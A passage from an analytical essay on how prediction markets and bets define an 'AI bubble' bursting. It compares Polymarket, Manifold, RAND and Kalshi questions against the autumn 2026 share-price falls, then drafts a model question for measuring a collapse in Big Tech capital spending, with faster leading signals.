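| Polymarket | three of six events occur, mostly falls in chip shares | end of 2026 | 6% (10 October) | one event clearly nearby, one arguably met from the start |
| Manifold, "in 2026" | Magnificent Seven fall 20% and stay down, or Nasdaq 100 falls 15% and major media call it an AI bubble bursting | end of 2026 | 25% (March) | nearly met: the 15% fall happened, the wording is in doubt |
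| Manifold, "before 2028" | three AI shares stay 30% down for three months, or AI venture funding falls for two quarters; and three major outlets call it an AI crash | end of 2027 | 39% (April) | not met, and too early to be |
| Manifold, "by X date" | a Magnificent Seven fund closes 35% lower within ten trading days | several, including end of 2026 | 20% for end of 2026 (May) | not met, nor close |
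| RAND Forecasting Initiative | "relevant equities" fall 30% | midterms, 3 November 2026 | 50% (starting value) | no agreed answer |
| Remmelt and Abramovitch | revenue falls below a threshold at two of three AI companies | end of 2026 | 16.7% (implied by the stakes) | can no longer be met |

Most of these odds date from before the fall, so they don't show how traders reacted to it.

The RAND question shows how much a deadline matters. Its period ended with the election, two days before the sharp drop of 5 November, so it excluded the worst of the autumn's fall. Anthropic, one of the equities the question names, now has a share price, but got it too late to count. Nobody is left to resolve the question either, because the RAND Forecasting Initiative has ended and its site is a read-only archive.

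### Closing prices and record highs

The Nasdaq 100 traded 20% below its record during the day on 25 November, and newspapers could report that fall. But analysts usually define a bear market by closing prices, so a careful judge could still deny that one had begun. The threshold was 25,089. A price feed on the page of 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nasdaq 100 sits just half a point from official bear market territory* (2026) shows 25,110.80, which is 19.9% below the peak and 22 points above the threshold. Because the gap is so small, a judge should rely on an official close rather than a website's feed.

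A question about whether the index "falls 20%" could therefore go either way, depending on a detail that its author may never have considered.

Polymarket's rules do specify closing prices, but one of the six events is that Nvidia's closing price is "down 50% from its all-time high", which could mean its highest closing price or its highest price at any moment. The difference could easily matter here. Nvidia was at $139.58 around noon on 4 December, down 7.3% (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Shares Slide 8%*). That price, the day's final loss of 7.8% and a fall of almost 45% from the record imply that the record was about $250 and that half of it is between $124 and $126.

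At 3 p.m. on 20 November, with an hour of trading left, the shares were at $129.01. A 14% loss by the close would have put them at about $125.50, in the middle of that range. Rounded percentages from news reports can't settle a case this close. A question can avoid this problem by stating the price itself ("a close at or below $X"), or at least by naming the data source and defining the high.

### Falls that reverse, and falls that take too long

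Suppose Nvidia did close at half its record on 20 November. It rose by 31% on the next trading day, so the condition would have been true for one weekend. It seems strange for a question about the end of a boom to depend on a single closing price, though Polymarket's rules don't rule this out.

Something similar happened in April 2025, before the Polymarket question existed. During the sell-off over American tariffs, chip shares were about 40% below their 2024 high and the server maker Super Micro was down by far more than half. Two of Polymarket's six conditions would have been met, or very nearly. Chip shares then recovered and reached new records.

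The "before 2028" question on Manifold avoids this problem by requiring that shares stay at least 30% below their peak for three months. Its author added some of this detail in February 2026, after a trader asked whether a two-month fall at two companies would be enough. Nvidia would probably have met the 30% condition throughout late November, since even after the 31% rebound it was about a third below its record. But a fall from an October peak can't satisfy a three-month rule before January 2027. The delay is worth accepting to exclude brief panics, as long as the deadline allows for it. A question with a three-month rule and a deadline of 31 December 2026 would in effect have closed in September.

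The "by X date" question has the opposite fault. It requires a fund holding the Magnificent Seven to close 35% lower within ten trading days, and nothing like that happened in the autumn. The Nasdaq 100 fell 20% over seven weeks, but all its companies other than six chip makers together contributed less than 8 of those 20 percentage points. The fund's holdings outside those six therefore can't have fallen nearly far enough.

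The ten-day rule would have resolved no throughout the dot-com crash, even though the Nasdaq Composite eventually fell 78% from its peak. In the ten trading days to 14 April 2000, about the worst stretch of that crash, the index fell by roughly 27%, which is below the rule's threshold. The S&P 500's fall of about 31% in the ten trading days that ended with Black Monday in October 1987 would also have been too small.

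One trader on the Manifold page made this objection in general terms, saying that shares could easily fall by half "a little too slowly" to count. He suggested counting a 40% fall from any peak if less than half of the loss was recovered within a year. The question's author answered that a bubble popping suggests something quick, and that he wasn't trying to capture the whole life of a bubble. That's a legitimate choice, but the title is broader than the rule, and a reader who sees only "will the AI bubble pop" beside a percentage will think the forecast includes slower falls.

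The same author had raised the threshold from 20% to 35% after trading began, following complaints that 20% was too small. He chose a figure between the 30% and 40% that another trader would accept. Only one person held a position at the time, and the change did not harm them. But the odds from before and after the change are for two different events, so they are not directly comparable.

### When newspapers decide

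Two of the Manifold questions depend on the words journalists use. For the "in 2026" question, a 15% fall in the Nasdaq 100 counts only if Bloomberg, Reuters, CNBC or the *Wall Street Journal* explicitly attributes it to an "AI bubble burst" or something similar.

The numerical half of this rule has been satisfied. If a 4.7% fall on 25 November left the index 20% below its peak, it had closed about 16% below the peak the day before. Whether the wording half has been satisfied is a matter of judgement. The headline of the Reuters report carried by The Straits Times refers to "fresh AI worries". EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026) uses the phrase "AI Sell-Off". Xplisset mentioned the bubble popping in a headline, but as a question and in a personal newsletter. An optimist could say that no major outlet has declared the bubble burst, while a pessimist could count "AI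 sell-off" as a similar characterisation.

A trader who bought yes at 25% in March put the chance at about 33%. He expected the wording to be easy to satisfy, arguing that so many people were talking about an AI bubble that any large fall in technology shares would get the label. In the discussion of the "before 2028" question, another trader said he was nervous about betting no because a few prominent outlets might call a passing scare the end of the bubble.

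Both were forecasting the habits of headline writers as much as the fate of the AI industry. Those habits can change for reasons unrelated to AI. An editor may avoid "crash" because a rival has just used it too early, or prefer it because it attracts readers. Journalists also tend to wait until a fall has lasted a year or two before confidently calling it a burst bubble, and by then a question with a short deadline has closed.

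People write such clauses to exclude a crash that has some other cause, such as a war or a sudden rise in interest rates, which share prices alone can't show. Nvidia's fall shows how hard it is to judge the cause. The Manifold rule for "before 2028" requires a downturn "primarily attributed to AI sector dynamics", and a judge could defend either answer. A scandal about a chief executive's relationships doesn't sound like an AI sector dynamic. But it became so important partly because Nvidia had lent its credit to other AI companies, and investors wondered what new leaders would do about its investments and guarantees, which run to billions of dollars.

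Comparing AI shares with the rest of the market is a more reliable way to filter out other causes. For example, a rule could require AI shares to fall at least 25 percentage points more than an index of other companies. This wouldn't identify the cause of a fall, but it would exclude most falls caused by wars or interest-rate shocks without asking anyone's opinion.

### Ninety days, and an event that came before the question

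Polymarket's six events are these:

- Nvidia's closing price is 50% below its all-time high.
- SOXX, a fund that holds chip shares, closes 40% below its all-time high.
- OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
- Another company acquires OpenAI.
- The rental price of the H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, stays at $1.00 or lower for five days in a row.
- One of five hardware suppliers (TSMC, ASML, Broadcom, Arista or Super Micro) closes 50% below its all-time high.

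Super Micro's shares peaked at almost $119 in March 2024, adjusted for a later split. When the market opened on 19 November 2025, they cost less than $40, about two thirds below the peak. If the rule only requires the price to be far enough below its peak, one of the three required events was already true on the first day. If the fall has to happen while the market is open, the shares would first have to recover and then fall again.

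The rules don't say which. In May 2026, a summary on the Polymarket page described the criteria as "three simultaneous triggers" with "none yet met". The rules don't require the events to be simultaneous, and the claim that none had been met is hard to reconcile with Super Micro's price. Traders who relied on the summary were in effect betting on a different question from traders who had checked the price.

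Then there is the timing. At least three events must have occurred "within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe". People could read this in at least three ways:

- The events must fall in the last 90 days before the deadline, which began on 2 October 2026. All of Nvidia's fall would count, and Super Micro's original fall would not.
- The events may fall up to 90 days after the deadline, so until 31 March 2027. This contradicts another sentence in the rules, which requires the downturn "by the specified date".
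- The three events must happen within 90 days of one another.

On the loosest readings, Super Micro counted as one event and Nvidia may have provided a second on 20 November. The outcome would then depend on whether the chip fund closed 40% below its high on any day before the deadline. On a strict reading, the market was still at least two events short. No one had bought OpenAI, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, so neither event involving the AI developers looked close.

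Two of the events are also doubtful signs of a downturn. The rental price of an ageing chip falls as better chips replace it, even in a healthy boom. And a company might buy OpenAI at a very high price because OpenAI was doing well.

A clearer rule could have avoided most of this. It could have said that three conditions must hold at the close on the same trading day, on or before 31 December 2026, and that any condition already true on the opening day does not count. Testing the finished rule on the day of publication, by checking which conditions were already met, would have taken a few minutes and caught the problem with Super Micro.

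### A bet that revenue settled early

Remmelt first offered to stake $3,125 against $25,000. He described this as odds of 1:7, or a 12.5% chance of a crash, but the odds were 1:8, which implies about 11%. In May 2025, he and Abramovitch settled on $5,000 against $25,000, which implies a 16.7% chance. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about 25% and Abramovitch put it at about 4%, so each expected to profit.

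They defined a crash as any two of the following: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. These criteria are the clearest of the six tests because they specify the companies, the quantity, the amount and the period, and include a rule for what to do if Nvidia renames the category.

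By early 2026 a crash in this sense was impossible. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* worked this out from published reports. OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, eight times its threshold, and had probably passed the threshold for 2026 by the end of February. Anthropic had also passed its threshold for both years. Even if Nvidia's sales had fallen to zero, only one of the three criteria would have been met. Abramovitch agreed and wrote that he had asked Remmelt for payment.

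Remmelt lost fairly, but the bet used the wrong quantity and the wrong date to test his belief. He thought a crash was likely by 2029 because AI companies were burning cash on data centres, and he expected it to come on the investment side, while subscription revenue might largely hold up. The bet was on revenue by the end of 2026. He had at first suggested measures of investment, but Abramovitch preferred measures that tariffs and interest rates wouldn't affect, and they compromised.

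The thresholds were also very low. Nvidia's data-centre revenue would have had to fall by about three quarters from its level at the time of the bet. American telecoms spending only halved after 2000, so an equally severe AI bust could have happened within the predicted time without meeting the Nvidia criterion.

Abramovitch shouldn't claim too much from his win either. He wrote in early 2026 that he saw no reason to believe there would be an AI crash. His bet is good evidence that he was right about customers, who kept paying, but not about share prices, and Nvidia's had fallen almost 45% by December.

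Metaculus, another forecasting site, has had its own question about an AI "bust or winter". Remmelt thought its criteria were much stricter than his idea of a crash, and its forecasters' estimate was far from his. People whose forecasts differ on this topic often think they disagree about AI when they mostly disagree about the threshold for a crash.

### Share prices standing in for spending

None of the six tests measures capital spending. Five can resolve yes based on share prices, and the bet uses revenue. The venture-funding clause in the "before 2028" question comes closest, but venture funds finance startups, whereas companies such as Amazon pay for most of the data centres.

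Share prices can fall sharply while investment stays high. In autumn 2026, Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value in seven weeks, during a year of record capital spending. If SOXX had also closed 40% down, Polymarket's question might have resolved yes, and people would have cited the result as proof that the AI investment boom had ended, even though Amazon was still planning to spend $220 billion.

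The "by X date" question could also wrongly resolve no during a spending collapse. If cheaper models led Meta and Microsoft to halve their chip orders, their shares could rise enough to offset Nvidia's fall in a Magnificent Seven fund.

Share prices have advantages as a measure, at least for questions about share prices themselves. They appear every day, nobody revises them, and companies can't redefine them the way they can redefine capex. They may also fall before investment does, as they did in the railway, telecoms and shale busts.

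Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts on future events, runs a narrow question of that sort, on whether the S&P 500 will rise above 8,000 in 2026. Kalshi settles it using S&P's own data. Traders put the chance at 72% on 13 October and 6% on 20 November. Because the question is narrow, a reader can tell exactly what traders changed their minds about, although the odds don't measure whether AI is in a bubble.

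### How much the odds are worth

Polymarket's price reflected the bets of a small group. In June 2026 its end-of-year question had 235 traders and about $15,000 available to trade against, according to CryptoSlate's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026), although Polymarket reported $2.8 million of trading across all the question's deadlines. One person with a few thousand dollars could have moved the price a long way.

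The price also fell from 20% in mid-June to the 6% that 24/7 Wall St. reported on 10 October, mostly because less time was left for a burst, rather than because traders had become far more optimistic. If the chance of a burst is the same every day, a 20% chance over the 198 days from mid-June shrinks to about 9% over the 82 days left on 10 October. The remaining drop of three percentage points may be random noise, because the market is so thinly traded.

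The odds on the ten-day fund question also look strange, for a different reason. In May, traders gave a 10% chance that the fund would crash by the end of September, 20% by the end of December and 22% by the end of March 2027. These odds imply that, if the fund had not already crashed, a crash was about four times as likely in the last quarter of 2026 as in the quarter after it. There is no obvious reason for such a difference, and probably few people had traded the later date. The 20% is also surprisingly high for a ten-day fall worse than those of 1987 and 2000, although seven shares do swing more than a whole index. Some traders may have relied on the question's title without reading its rule.

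### The case for composites and judges

Composite rules have many faults, but a single number can depend too much on one company. A question that used only Nvidia's share price would have come close to resolving as an AI bust in November, in large part because of one man's conduct. Abramovitch had anticipated something like this. When he put his chance of losing at 4%, he was thinking mostly of one company collapsing through fraud or internal turmoil. His bet required two criteria out of three, which protected him from that.

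A composite question works only if its parts can move separately. Three of Polymarket's six events are falls in chip-related shares, which tend to happen together. If each has a 20% chance, the chance of all three is under 1% if they are independent and 20% if they always coincide. In practice it will be much nearer 20%, so requiring three of the six events is a weaker test than it sounds. A composite of share prices, spending and borrowing costs would be less prone to this problem. It would also be harder to interpret if only one part resolved yes, which is a reason to publish the parts as separate questions and let readers combine them.

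The other alternative is to let people judge. In *Invitation for bets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether an AI bubble will have popped by 2034, the proposer of a $20 charity bet wanted a panel of judges to decide unanimously. The proposer argued that exact criteria take a long time to write and that there is a real risk of discovering later that they were wrong. Polymarket's 90-day clause gives this worry some support. *Long list of AI questions* similarly words many of its questions in terms of a "resolution council", a group that would investigate and give a considered opinion on matters too complicated for a formula.

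Sensible judges would have handled the autumn well, ignoring Super Micro's old losses, waiting to see whether Nvidia's rebound held, and noticing that spending was at a record. But forecasters have to predict the judges as well as the event, and the judges will know how things turned out when they decide what the question meant. Requiring unanimity also makes a mistaken yes unlikely but a mistaken no quite common. If five judges each independently had an 80% chance of recognising a real bust, all five would recognise it only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

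A panel is probably the better choice for a $20 bet between friends. Strangers scoring a forecast years later should use written numerical criteria wherever they can, with judges named in advance to fill gaps such as a merger, a renamed accounting category or a data source that has shut down. On the day the question opens, the judges could also write down how they would rule on a few awkward cases, starting with a one-day close at half the record price.

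## Writing resolution criteria for a collapse in AI spending

None of the existing questions and bets measures capital spending, so anyone who wants to forecast a spending collapse needs to write a new question. That requires about ten choices, some of which can change the answer from no to yes, though most look like bookkeeping. For example, Microsoft's spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 30% higher than a year before by one measure and 103% higher by another.

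### Which companies count

The simplest list of companies to track is Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. All four report under US accounting rules for the same calendar quarters, and their figures go back far enough to test a resolution rule on past data. *Tracking the AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals* (Armani, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of nearly $1 trillion for global AI investment in 2026. The four companies plan to spend more than $700 billion, so they probably account for well over half of the global total, even excluding what they spend on warehouses and offices.

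Trouble may start at Oracle or SpaceX, since both spend more cash than they bring in, which is a reason to add them to the total. But both are small next to the other four, so a deep cut at Oracle would barely move the total. A separate question about Oracle would show that cut better. Oracle's quarters also end a month earlier than the others', and SpaceX's capex includes rockets.

A writer could instead let the list change, for example by counting whichever five companies are spending the most at the time. That would cover a future in which OpenAI builds most of its own data centres. It would also make the question more likely to resolve no, because a company that cut deeply would drop off the list and a bigger spender would replace it.

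None of the four companies publishes a separate figure for AI. Microsoft comes closest, by splitting its capex into short-lived assets, mainly processors, and long-lived ones, mainly buildings. Short-lived assets made up roughly half of its capex in the September quarter of 2025 and about three quarters a year later. But they include processors for ordinary cloud services, and the other companies don't publish a matching split. Total capex is safer to use, though it falls by a smaller percentage than AI spending does. If AI made up 80% of the total, AI spending would have to drop by about 31% to bring the total down by 25%.

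### Which line in the accounts

A company can buy or lease a data centre. Accountants call a lease a finance lease when it resembles a purchase, for instance because it covers most of the building's useful life. Other leases are operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rent. Microsoft's figures for the September quarter, in billions of dollars, show how much measured spending depends on how leases are treated.

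| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex as Microsoft reports it, with finance leases | 34.9 | 45.2 | 30% |
| The same without finance leases | 23.8 | 37.8 | 59% |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | 19.4 | 39.4 | 103% |

Finance leases fell from $11.1 billion to $7.4 billion between the two quarters, which held down the growth of the first measure. The other two measures differ because Microsoft receives some goods before it pays for them, as it explained in 2025.

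Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease in capex when the lease starts, while Meta counts principal as it makes repayments, as Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) notes. A 15-year finance lease worth $12 billion would add $12 billion to Microsoft's capex in one quarter, but an average of $0.2 billion a quarter to Meta's over the 15 years.

Amazon calculates free cash flow by subtracting purchases of property and equipment, net of proceeds from sales and incentives, from operating cash flow. In the twelve months to June 2026, its operating cash flow was $161.4 billion and its free cash flow was −$7.6 billion, which implies net purchases of $169 billion. Amazon has also shifted from finance leases towards cash purchases. According to its annual reports, property acquired under finance leases fell from $13.7 billion in 2019 to less than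 $1 billion in 2022, while cash purchases nearly quadrupled, from $16.9 billion to $63.6 billion. The total of leases and cash purchases only about doubled.

For a while, Amazon published several versions of free cash flow to deal with this. For the year to September 2024, Amazon reported $47.7 billion by the main version and $44.9 billion after repayments on finance leases.

A company can also change its capex figure without changing its plans. When Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres, its expected capex for 2026 fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, CFO Dive reported. American companies commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the asset's remaining life. A 15-year lease meets that threshold if the building is assumed to last 15 years, but not if it is assumed to last 25, because the lease then covers only 60% of its life. The same contract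 can then become an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out of capex.

Cash paid for property and equipment, before subtracting any proceeds, is probably the best measure for the main question. All four companies report it in their cash flow statements, and it doesn't change when a company revises its assumption about how long a building will last. But it falls when companies rent data centres instead of buying them, even if just as many are built. A companion question should therefore add the value of all finance and operating leases that begin in each quarter, which companies disclose in the notes to their accounts. If the main question resolves yes and the companion no, the companies have probably switched to renting.

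### Data centres that someone else owns

Some AI investment doesn't appear in anyone's published capex. In October 2025 Meta formed a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl to build its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture, and Meta rents the buildings, so most of the construction cost is never included in Meta's capex.

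Future leases are larger still. Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun on 30 June 2026, mostly for data centres, according to its annual report, as cited in techstock01's newsletter post *Microsoft*. That is nearly twice the company's planned capex for the year, although the leases start between its 2027 and 2033 financial years.

The main question should leave out such partner-built projects, and the companion question will count them when their leases begin. Many of the partners are private and publish no quarterly accounts, and including their projects would count some assets twice, once as the partner's construction and again as the tenant's lease. Leaving them out does understate the boom. It may also delay a yes resolution, because partners that build with borrowed money could well stop before Microsoft does.

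### One quarter or four

Using a single quarter's capex resolves a forecast fastest but least reliably. Late deliveries can lower the figure, as they did at Microsoft in the September quarter of 2026, and one-off purchases can raise it. For example, Alphabet's capex in the first quarter of 2018 included $2.4 billion for Chelsea Market, a building in Manhattan.

Adding up the latest four quarters of spending smooths out late deliveries and unusual purchases, but the total responds slowly to a cut. If companies have been spending $200 billion a quarter and then cut to $120 billion, quarterly spending falls 40%, but after one quarter the four-quarter total has fallen only 10%, from $800 billion to $720 billion.

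| Quarter | Spending ($ billion) | Four-quarter total | Fall from peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last before the cut | 200 | 800 | |
| First after | 120 | 720 | 10% |
| Second after | 120 | 640 | 20% |
| Third after | 120 | 560 | 30% |
| Fourth after | 120 | 480 | 40% |

The cut is 40% from the start, but the total doesn't cross a 25% threshold until the third quarter. If the companies made the cut in January 2028, the public would learn of the crossing around the end of October. When spending has been flat, a cut of *c* lowers the total by *c*/4 in each of the next four quarters, so the total reaches a threshold *T* after 4*T*/*c* quarters, rounded up. A 50% cut reaches the 25% threshold in two quarters, and a 25% cut takes four.

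Growth before the cut delays the crossing further. If spending had grown 10% a quarter to reach $200 billion, the four-quarter total would peak at about $697 billion. After the same 40% cut, to $120 billion, the total would be 20% below its peak in the third quarter and 31% below it in the fourth, so it would cross the threshold a quarter later than in the table.

This delay is worth accepting to avoid false alarms, as long as forecasters know about it and the deadline allows for it. People who want an earlier warning can use faster signals.

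### Level or growth

A question about growth in spending would detect a slowdown sooner than one about the level of spending. The four companies' capex is on course to grow by almost 80% in 2026. If it grew by only 10% in 2027, chip makers that had prepared for another 80% would suffer badly, but spending would still be at a record and few people would call that a collapse. A question writer can use zero as the only threshold for growth and treat it as a separate, milder outcome than a collapse.

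The spending level should be in ordinary dollars, though changes in hardware prices will distort it. Microsoft told analysts in July that higher component prices had added to its capex. Armani cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that the price of DRAM, the main type of computer memory, will have risen by more than 400% between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026. If memory made up a fifth of a company's capex and the price of memory halved, capex would fall by 10% with the company buying exactly the same machines. Adjusting for this would need an agreed price index for AI hardware, so it's simpler to require a fall in capex of well over 10%.

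### How far and for how long

Cheaper memory or a new lease rule is unlikely to cause a 25% fall alone. A 50% fall is roughly what happened to American telecoms after 2000. Both are worth asking about because they describe very different futures. If spending reached $1 trillion in 2027, as Fitzgerald thinks likely, a 25% fall would take it back to $750 billion, slightly above the record plans for 2026. Suppliers would be in serious trouble, but it would be odd to call that the end of AI investment. A 50% fall would take spending to $500 billion, not far above the 2025 level.

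The criteria should also require the fall to last, because a brief fall may only mean that companies postponed purchases. Suppose an earthquake in Taiwan halves deliveries for two quarters, and companies catch up over the next two. Quarterly spending goes from 200 to 100, 100, 300 and 300. The four-quarter total goes from 800 to 700, 600, 700 and 800, so it reaches the threshold of a 25% fall once. Requiring the total to be at or below the threshold at the end of two quarters in a row rules out this case and delays resolution by only three months.

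### Late accounts, mergers and corrections

Large American companies have 40 days after the end of a quarter to file their accounts, and 60 days after the end of a financial year. The criteria should therefore say that a deadline refers to when the spending happened, and allow time afterwards for companies to file. A question also needs a rule for late accounts, because the server maker Super Micro filed its 2024 annual report about six months late. It needs a rule for half-yearly accounts too, because President Trump proposed in 2025 to let companies report every six months.

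Mergers can hide a collapse. If Microsoft bought a company that was spending $40 billion a year on data centres, Microsoft's total would rise without anyone building more. Adding the acquired company's past spending to Microsoft's earlier totals fixes this. If a court broke up Alphabet, the criteria should count the spending of all the parts.

Companies sometimes correct old figures. In June 2002, during the telecoms bust, WorldCom admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as capital spending over five quarters, so its real investment had been much lower than it reported. Resolution criteria have to specify which version of the figures counts. The version on file on the day of resolution is the most practical, because reopening old questions after each correction would leave forecasters unsure of their scores for years.

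### A model question

Before the end of 2029, will combined capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft (a) pause, (b) fall by 25%, or (c) fall by 50%?

1. Spending means cash paid for property and equipment, before subtracting proceeds from sales or incentives, as stated in each company's cash flow statement. Amounts are in US dollars, without adjustment for inflation.
2. The annual total at the end of a quarter is the four companies' spending in that quarter and the three before it. The peak is the highest annual total at the end of any earlier quarter, starting with December 2025.
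3. Level (a) resolves yes if the annual total is no higher than a year earlier at the end of two quarters in a row. Level (b) resolves yes if the total is at least 25% below the peak at the end of two quarters in a row. Level (c) works like (b), but with a fall of at least 50%.
4. Both quarters must end between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029. A level that hasn't met its condition by then resolves no once the accounts are in.
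5. The cause of a fall makes no difference.
6. If a company files late, its earnings release will do. If it publishes neither within 180 days, the judges estimate its spending. If companies move to half-yearly reports, two half-years replace the four quarters, and one half-year-end replaces two quarter-ends.
7. If one of the four merges with another company, the merged company counts in full, and the judges add the other company's past spending to the earlier totals. If one of the four splits, all parts count.
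8. The figures on file on the day of resolution are final.
9. Three judges, named before the question opens, settle by majority anything these rules leave unclear. They publish their reasons within 30 days.

Rule 5 counts a fall in spending whatever its cause. Judges would struggle to separate causes, as the argument over Nvidia's fall showed, and a lender to a data centre loses money in any case. Some people will dislike the rule because the question could resolve yes after a blockade of Taiwan, even if customers wanted more AI than ever. Anyone who cares about the cause can ask a separate question, such as whether revenue from AI services was still growing when spending fell.

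Spending is at a record when the question opens, so no level is already met. Cuts would have to begin earlier than the deadline suggests. If spending is flat beforehand, a 40% cut would have to begin by the first quarter of 2029 for level (b) to resolve yes, and a 60% cut by the last quarter of 2028 for level (c). Forecasters could also answer the same question with deadlines in 2028 and 2031.

### The model question on past cases

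The rules should count the telecoms bust as a collapse but exclude smaller cuts. The table applies them to that bust, the cloud slowdown of 2019, and 2023, when Meta cut its spending. The telecoms figures cover the whole American industry by calendar year. The other figures are approximate sums from the companies' quarterly accounts, and only Meta's include lease payments.

| Case | Largest fall in quarterly spending | Largest fall in annual total | (a) Pause | (b) Quarter | (c) Half |
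|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US telecoms, 2000–2003 | not available | 52% | yes | yes | yes, narrowly |
| The four companies, 2018–2019 | 24% | 3% | no | no | no |
| Meta alone, 2022–2024 | 33% | 17% | yes | no | no |
| The four companies, 2022–2023 | 15% | 5% | yes | no | no |

Telecoms spending fell from $118 billion in 2000 to about $110 billion in 2001, roughly $70 billion in 2002 and $57 billion in 2003. A question asked in early 2000 with a deadline at the end of 2002 would have resolved yes at level (b) and no at level (c). Spending took another year to fall by half, and it passed that threshold by only two percentage points, so data from a slightly different set of companies might not have shown a fall of half.

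The two later episodes show why it's worth waiting for four quarters. In early 2019, the four companies' combined spending fell from about $19 billion to about $14 billion in one quarter. Meta's spending fell from $9.5 billion in the third quarter of 2022 to $6.4 billion three quarters later. Under a rule based on single quarters and a 25% threshold, Meta's fall would have counted as a collapse, and the four companies' combined fall in 2019 would have come within a percentage point of counting as one.

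Level (a) would have resolved yes in 2023, because the four companies' annual total was lower than a year earlier at the end of both September and December. That would have been correct, since spending did pause. But it was also about the worst time to expect a bust, because the AI boom was just starting. A pause deserves attention, but it shouldn't count as a success for someone who forecast a collapse.

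American mobile companies' capex fell slowly by roughly a quarter after the 4G build-out. This case is harder to classify, because whether it meets level (b) depends on the exact figures. If such a slow decline began after the question opened, the three-year limit would exclude most of it. That seems fine, because suppliers can adjust to a slow decline much more easily than to a sudden one.

These tests are a weak check on the rules because the thresholds were chosen with the same cases in mind. The 2029 result will be a better check.

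### Faster signals

The model question may not resolve until early 2030. To learn something sooner, forecasters can use a question cluster, a set of narrow questions that together stand for a broad one. Five signals are worth including, though each can mislead in a different way.

Companies update their spending guidance every quarter, and it extends furthest ahead. But Microsoft's guidance for 2026 fell from $190 billion to about $170 billion because of the lease change and late deliveries, so a question about whether it would cut guidance by 10% would have resolved yes even though its plans hadn't shrunk. Share prices may also influence what companies announce. Alphabet's shares fell about 7% in July after it raised its capex plan, while Microsoft's rose 15.5% the day after it kept its underlying plan unchanged, according to CFO Dive.

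Nvidia's data-centre revenue shows what its customers are buying now. It can fall for reasons unrelated to total spending, for instance if Google and Amazon use more chips of their own design. Market odds on this revenue would be useful, but few people trade contracts on it. By August, contracts on the valuations of AI companies had attracted $230 million of trading on Polymarket and Kalshi. Armani found only $124,000 of trading in contracts on Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Nvidia's profit margin and Broadcom's AI revenue.

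GPU rental indexes track the hourly price of renting the chips that train and run AI models. If the price falls, data centres may be adding chips faster than customers can use them. The price of fibre-optic capacity similarly collapsed after the 1990s telecoms boom. In 2026 the evidence mostly pointed away from such a glut. The hourly H100 price implied by bets on Kalshi rose from about $1.70 in March to about $2.75 in August. An index from the data company Ornn put the newer B200 at $6.17 an hour on 17 August, though that was 13% lower than four weeks earlier. Polymarket traders then gave the B200 a 5% chance of ending the year below $3.50, and had never given it more than 13%.

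A question about chip rents has to name an index, because there are competing ones. Kalshi and Polymarket use Ornn's, while the exchange operator CME Group planned to launch futures in October based on Silicon Data's indexes. Chips also lose value as they age. If a chip's rent normally fell by 30% a year, it would halve in two years without any bust, so a question about a fixed price should have a deadline of a year or so. Even then, a memory shortage could keep rents high by making new servers expensive while demand weakened.

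A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a safer one. Oracle's spread is the obvious one to watch, because the company depends on lenders and its bonds trade publicly. Comparing it with the average for companies with similar credit ratings removes most of the effect of a market-wide scare. But Oracle may be in trouble when Amazon isn't, and much of the lending to data-centre builders is private, so it has no public price.

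Investors who borrow heavily can also get into trouble without AI spending falling. In July 2026 South Korea's main share index fell 33%, led by the makers of AI memory chips. Armani reports that one heavily indebted AI fund lost 67%. Alphabet raised its planned capital spending that month.

The revenue of AI companies is the most direct signal of whether the investment will pay off. Anthropic now has to publish quarterly accounts, but OpenAI is private, and leaked revenue figures rarely include the method of calculation. Cloud companies' results help to fill the gap. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its earnings release for the September quarter, gives a backlog of contracted revenue of $677 billion. That was 73% more than a year before but $1 billion less than in June, so it could support either an optimistic or a pessimistic view. Profits are a worse signal because investment gains can distort them.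 Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included a pre-tax gain of $53.4 billion, mainly from its investments in Anthropic.

Here is one possible question for each signal, all with a deadline at the end of 2027. The thresholds are judgement calls.

| Signal | Question | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Spending guidance | Will two of the four companies cut the midpoint of their capex guidance for a year by at least 10%, with no change of definition and no cut due to late deliveries? | earnings calls |
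| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Will it be at least 20% below its highest earlier quarter? | Nvidia's accounts |
| GPU rents | Will the B200 average less than $3.50 an hour over a calendar month? | Ornn index |
| Credit spreads | Will Oracle's ten-year bonds yield at least two percentage points more than the average BBB-rated bond of similar length for 20 trading days in a row? | bond prices |
| AI company revenue | Will Anthropic's revenue fall for two quarters in a row? | Anthropic's accounts |

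It's more useful to ask forecasters for a pair of conditional probabilities than to add up the yeses into a single score. The score would be misleading because several of these signals would move together in a bust and some would move in a false alarm. The pair could be the chance of level (b) if GPU rents fall below $3.50 and the chance if they don't. A forecaster who gives 30% and 25% doesn't think rents matter much, while one who gives 50% and 8% should change their forecast a lot when the question about rents resolves.

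### What a spending total leaves out

Some people object that precise questions like these are too narrow. Most people who worry about an AI bust care about lost jobs, failed lenders or stalled research, which cash flow statements don't report.

The objection is partly right. If the price of computing halved, the four companies could spend 25% less and still buy 50% more computing. Level (b) would then resolve yes in what might be an excellent year for AI. Spending could also hold up for a year or two because of signed orders, even while new data centres stood half empty. The question would then resolve no, or resolve yes too late to be useful.

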